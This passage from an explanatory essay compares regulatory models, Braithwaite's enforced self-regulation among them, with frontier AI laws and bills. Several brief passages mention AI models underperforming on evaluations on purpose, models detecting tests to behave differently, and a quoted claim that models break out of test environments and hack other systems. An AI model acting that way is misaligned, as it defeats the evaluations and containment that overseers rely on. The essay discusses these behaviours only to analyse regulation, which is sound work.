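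Firms and local officials might also agree on lax rules. Braithwaite would prevent this with national minimums, such as a limit on coal dust that no mine could negotiate. Senior managers might pressure the compliance group by cutting its budget or giving it worse offices, even if its director reports to the chief executive. Small firms could not support such a group, so the state would have to inspect them directly. Braithwaite gives less weight to the objections that approval causes delay, that courts may not accept privately written law, that the law may lose moral force if it differs between firms, and that companies would gain too much power over their staff.

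Braithwaite concedes that there is "no satisfactory answer" to the danger that companies will write loopholes into their rules. He suspects that complicated general laws are just as easy to evade, but says that only evidence can settle the question.

Coglianese and Lazer say that management-based regulation resembles enforced self-regulation. In both, the firm works out its own controls under government oversight. But Braithwaite's model requires the government to approve the firm's rules, while a management-based rule may not, and the American rules on meat and seafood do not. The legal force of the firm's document can also differ. A Massachusetts firm is not legally bound to follow its own plan for toxic chemicals, whereas under enforced self-regulation the approved rules bind the firm like any other law. Those rules need not concern planning, since a company could write itself a prescriptive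 rule about equipment or a performance standard for emissions. Enforced self-regulation specifies who writes and enforces a rule, while the prescriptive, performance-based and management-based categories describe what the rule requires, so a single scheme can be classified in both ways.

### Tests and criticisms

Nielsen and Parker observe in their 2009 article *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* that researchers had rarely tested responsive regulation theory as a whole, although its policy ideals drew on substantial evidence. They distinguish a tit-for-tat version of the theory from one that builds on restorative justice, which emphasises dialogue and repairing harm.

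In separate work, Parker and Nielsen examined how businesses saw the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. Seeing the agency as a threat had some influence on how firms managed compliance. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes towards it. That supports the theory, but only a minority of firms saw the agency as responsive. Causation may also run the other way, since complying well may lead firms to think better of their regulator.

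*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement*, a 2019 article, hypothesizes that the success of tit for tat depends on whether the regulator can bring the law into line with what firms consider right. If a firm thinks a rule is senseless, a heavier penalty may only confirm its low opinion of the regulator.

*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) places the pyramid alongside other advice to enforcers, including risk-based regulation and the idea that a regulator should respond to an organisation's reasons for not complying. Reasons matter because a firm that breaks a rule through incompetence needs help more than punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite allow for this, since their regulator can urge the firm to hire a consultant. A harder problem is a breach that could cause a disaster before the agency has moved far up the pyramid. The agency could start higher up, but it would then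 lose much of the benefit of trying persuasion first.

Braithwaite's own view has shifted somewhat. *Responsive regulation*, on his website, describes flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid and adds a second set of steps for encouraging firms that do well. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) discusses newer evidence from Schell-Busey and colleagues, whose review of many studies found that more frequent inspections and a mixture of interventions reduce corporate crime. Braithwaite finds their conclusions credible within the considerable limits of the data. But an agency can mix its methods without escalating in the order the pyramid prescribes, so the review supports only part of the theory.

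### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, has a good deal in common with enforced self-regulation. It requires large frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework, which is a written policy on how they assess and control severe risks, including risks from models that they use only internally. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They do not themselves compare the law with enforced self-regulation.

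| | Braithwaite's model | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rules?** | The company | The company |
| **Who approves them?** | The regulator, after outside comment | Nobody outside the company |
| **Who enforces them internally?** | An independent compliance group | Whoever the company chooses |
| **Who reports problems to the state?** | The compliance director, who must report when managers overrule the group | The company must report serious incidents, and the law protects some employees who report dangers |
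| **What is the penalty for breaking them?** | A criminal penalty, which can include prison | A civil fine |

The most important difference is that enforced self-regulation requires the regulator to approve a firm's rules in advance, and SB 53 does not. Braithwaite describes an older American rule on oil spills that is closer to SB 53 in this respect. Firms that stored oil had to write a plan for preventing spills and could be fined $5,000 a day for departing from it, but the EPA reviewed the plan only after a spill. Even so, a professional engineer had to certify the plan beforehand, and SB 53 requires nothing equivalent.

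If a regulator doesn't have to approve companies' promises, a law that punishes broken ones encourages companies to promise little. Braithwaite saw the same problem in accounting law, where prosecutors struggled to convict firms of failing to give a "true and fair" account because experts disagreed about what the phrase meant. He wanted regulators to reject such wording and insist on something specific. California cannot do this with developers' safety frameworks. A developer can also amend its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

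Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, found that the frameworks demand little. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

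Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores on this scale are not surprising. But a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The companies could therefore promise much more without inventing new practices. The scores depend partly on the raters' judgement, and they measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do.

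Checking what a company does requires access to its internal information. An outside evaluator normally needs the company's consent to get it, and has no power to order a change.

### The case for supervisors

A government could give its own staff that access. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for supervisors, who are officials with the power to demand information and wide discretion over how to use it. Because such officials can do a great deal with limited oversight, the article would allow supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve it. The article concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions because no other form of regulation can control the risks while preserving the benefits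 of innovation.

Supervisors would fill some of the gaps in SB 53. They could question a vague framework before anything went wrong, compare it with what the company does, and match their response to the company's behaviour, as the pyramid requires. But they would need enough expertise to judge the company's answers, and most American meat inspectors lacked the expertise to judge food safety plans.

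Capture would also be a serious risk. The study of 96 Australian agencies found that regulators were less likely to prosecute when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back repeatedly, and recruited many of them from that industry. Supervisors of frontier AI would deal with only a few developers and would probably have to hire people who had worked for them. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to show an outside group everything the regulator sees, but that would be hard to apply here because some of the information could help someone steal or misuse a model.

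## How do AI governance scholars classify rules for frontier AI?

Some AI governance scholars classify rules by what they target, as Coglianese and Lazer did, while others classify them by how specific they are or who should write them.

### Licences and private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield listed four methods of regulation: prescriptive, performance-based and management-based rules, and licensing, under which a firm needs official permission before it can operate or sell its product. Licensing can overlap with the other three because it sets only when a firm needs permission. A government could grant that permission for installing a specified filter (prescriptive), passing a test (performance-based) or submitting a sound plan (management-based).

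Clark and Hadfield doubted that governments could keep up with AI by any of these methods. They proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulation from one of them. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would set the outcomes they had to achieve and withdraw the licences of those that failed. This is in effect performance-based regulation of the regulators, so the government must be able to measure the outcomes it sets. If a private regulator's clients have never caused a catastrophe, the government can't tell from that alone whether the regulator is good at its job or just lucky.

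A more modest version appears in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives under which verifiers would assess companies but not write rules for them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026), the July version would have required the largest developers to hire a government-licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

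Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the organisation Fathom, supported the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so a competitive market of verifiers will work better than trying to write perfect rules. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no such market exists yet. ARI wants the government to do the checking first and gradually hand it over to private firms if they become capable of it.

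The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, adds that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessment could be faster and more independent. Having so few potential clients also makes lenient private auditing a greater danger here than in food safety, because a verifier with two of the labs as clients could hardly afford to lose either.

### From principles to rules

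*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts requirements by how specific they are. Its spectrum runs from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules, such as a requirement that developers test for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know what behaviour it wants, but they cost more to enforce.

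Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, while governments urgently build up their expertise. Requirements should probably become more specific over time. The advice depends on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
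- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator will accept.

Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The American experience with meat inspection makes the sixth assumption look the most doubtful. An agency that oversees five companies could hire more specialised staff than one that oversees thousands of plants, though it would have to compete with those companies for that staff.

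The framework includes two questions about each of nine safety practices: how specific should the requirement be at most, and who should specify it? One practice is model evaluation, which means testing what a model can do. A law could require only that models be safe, require tests for dangerous capabilities, or specify the test protocol. On the assumptions above, the second option looks best for now. The developer would choose the tests and the regulator would examine the choice. If one protocol proved reliable, the regulator or a standards body could later write it into a rule.

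Another of the nine practices is securing model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Developers can borrow from ordinary computer security, which is much older than model evaluation. A regulator could therefore prescribe some measures early, such as a log of everyone who has access to the weights. A duty to resist theft by a foreign government would probably have to be more general, because the thieves' methods change.

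A rule's specificity is separate from which of the three kinds it belongs to. Writers sometimes use "performance-based" and "principle-based" interchangeably because both leave the method to the firm, but a performance standard can be as exact as the three-foot railway rule, and a planning duty can be vague or detailed. A lawmaker who follows the advice to start with principles must therefore still decide whether the principle should concern the developer's actions, results or planning.

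### Leashes and guardrails

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour management-based regulation for AI. They compare fixed rules, including both prescriptions and set levels of performance, to guardrails, which keep cars on a known road. A leash lets a dog explore but needs a person to hold it, and they think AI regulation should similarly leave room for new uses while requiring firms to monitor their systems.

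Some AI governance scholars argue that regulation works by generalising. A regulator can set a standard design or test when products are fairly stable and cause known problems for reasons people understand. AI lacks that stability. The term "AI" covers tools that detect skin cancer, recommend films or write computer code. These tools differ in structure and training data, and their developers keep changing them.

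A fixed rule can miss its target. For example, a regulator might try to prevent discrimination by banning developers from using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate through postcodes, which often correlate with race. The ban might even stop a developer from using racial data to check whether its model discriminates.

Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow uses of AI, such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which regulators can test the same way as any other brakes. They think such tests are much harder to apply to general-purpose models, because people use these models for so many things.

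However, their article covers AI as a whole, and most of this variety is between applications. Coglianese and Lazer's original condition concerned whether the regulated firms are alike. A law on frontier AI applies to a few companies that build broadly similar models, so the argument from variety is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general.

### Where safety cases belong

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. A safety case covers one system in one setting, whereas a safety framework describes how a company will handle risks across its models.

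For a frontier model, the main claim might be that it cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could support this by showing that the model failed the relevant tests, but it would also have to show that the testers tried hard enough and that the model did not underperform on purpose. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls this an argument from inability. Once a model gains the ability, the developer must instead argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause it.

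A duty to write a safety case is management-based, since the firm analyses its own risks and chooses its evidence. If the regulator must also accept the case before the firm can operate, as with British offshore operators, the duty becomes part of a licensing scheme. If the law sets a maximum probability of disaster, the firm uses the safety case to prove that it meets a performance standard. That proof would rest on a prediction, with the risk of "legitimate self-delusion" that worried participants at the 2002 workshop.

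### How actual laws and bills fit

The European Union's AI Act combines several kinds of rule. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, while Articles 9 and 10 cover systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it matters most for frontier developers.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US proposals that were pending in early December 2026: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

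In the table, "inferred" means that the label follows from Coglianese and Lazer's definitions, but no scholar cited here has applied it to the provision.

| Provision | Kind of rule | Reason | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 5** | Prescriptive | Names practices that firms may not engage in | Coglianese and Crum, who treat bans as guardrails |
| **AI Act, Article 9** | Management-based | Requires firms to identify risks, control them and keep the process up to date | Inferred |
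| **AI Act, Article 10** | Mainly prescriptive | Specifies properties that training data must have | Coglianese and Crum, who call it a guardrail |
| **AI Act, Article 55** | Management-based | Requires developers to evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents | Inferred |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Management-based, with outside verifiers | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Inferred |
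| **MONITOR Act** | Licensing | Requires approval before release | Hashim and colleagues |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Mixed | Combines safety frameworks, government standards, power to block release and liability | Inferred |

The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025 and the duties in Article 55 since August 2025. Most duties under Articles 9 and 10 were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most systems.

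None of the American proposals is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the first version went to two House committees on 23 July. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline in November. Their press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the bill as a minimum standard that states can build on.

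American developers already face something like licensing. ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases "based on unspecified criteria", and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as effectively formalizing the current approach. Without published criteria, a developer cannot tell whether it needs a particular safeguard, a test result or a better plan.

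The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a benchmark for its verifiers. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which the bill defined by harms such as 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. This is a performance standard, but a very loose one that compares two predictions. A developer that expected its model to cure diseases could use the standard to justify a considerable chance of disaster.

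The SAFE AI Act's liability rule falls outside the three main kinds of regulation. It would hold developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The National Academies would call this macro-ends regulation, because it penalises the harm without specifying a cause or a precaution.

### Do the conditions for management-based rules hold?

Management-based regulation suits cases where outputs are costly to measure and firms differ from one another or change their technology quickly. Differences between firms matter because an agency cannot write a separate rule for each of several thousand seafood plants, though it could for five AI developers.

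Rapid change is a much stronger reason not to write detailed rules into law. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so a detailed rule in the law could be out of date before it applied.

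If capabilities are getting harder to measure, regulators will also find it harder to set limits on them. As models improve, evaluators need longer and harder tasks to find what the models can't do, and answers to many realistic tasks are difficult to score. Even a perfect capability score would be only a proxy for harm, which also depends on safeguards and on how people use the model.

That seems to favour management-based rules, but it also weakens them, because developers rely on the same measurements to make their plans. A safety framework may commit a developer to stronger precautions once a model reaches a certain capability, but the commitment is of little use if the developer cannot tell when the model has reached it.

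Management-based regulation depends on firms knowing more about their risks than the government does, or being able to find out more cheaply. Frontier developers probably meet that condition, since they have the models, the staff and the records. But that may not be enough. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and that many safety practices are still new, and both points apply to developers as well as regulators. A developer may know every detail of how it trained a model and still not know what the model could do once millions of people use it.

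Accidents are further evidence that developers miss risks. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and METR has investigated one hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer can revise its plan after such an incident faster than a legislature can revise a statute. But revising a plan helps only if the first mistake is survivable, so planning is a weaker safeguard against catastrophes than against frequent, small failures like a batch of undercooked shrimp.

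### The case for firmer rules

Prescriptive rules make the most sense where a precaution is already known to work. For example, an inspector doesn't need to judge how dangerous a model is to confirm that the company restricts access to its weights. Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could be written as rules from the start. The objection that fixed rules become outdated is weaker if the rules only set a minimum and the developer must still look for other risks.

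One argument for prior approval is that an agency cannot escalate through an enforcement pyramid after a catastrophe. Another is that reviewing a few developers' models should be more manageable than reviewing every food plant. But the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the effectiveness of required pre-release assessment depends on the capacity of CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. If the agency has too few staff, it must either delay releases or approve models it has not properly examined.

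Release may also be too late to intervene, because developers use their models internally first. A model that speeds up AI research can have large effects before any customer sees it. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators inside the companies test models before both internal and external deployment. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act relies on independent verification organisations instead.

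Measurable thresholds would leave less to an official's judgement. The July FRONTIER Act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which a developer can estimate before training begins. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how quickly its models gain capabilities, or on what goes into building them. If CAISI also had to approve the limits, this would come close to enforced self-regulation.

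A limit on capabilities is only as reliable as the tests used to enforce it. A model that detected a test and behaved differently could evade the limit, much as Volkswagen's software cheated the emissions test, even if its developer didn't intend it. Limits on computing power are easier to verify, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. A company could therefore stay within such a limit while its models became more dangerous.
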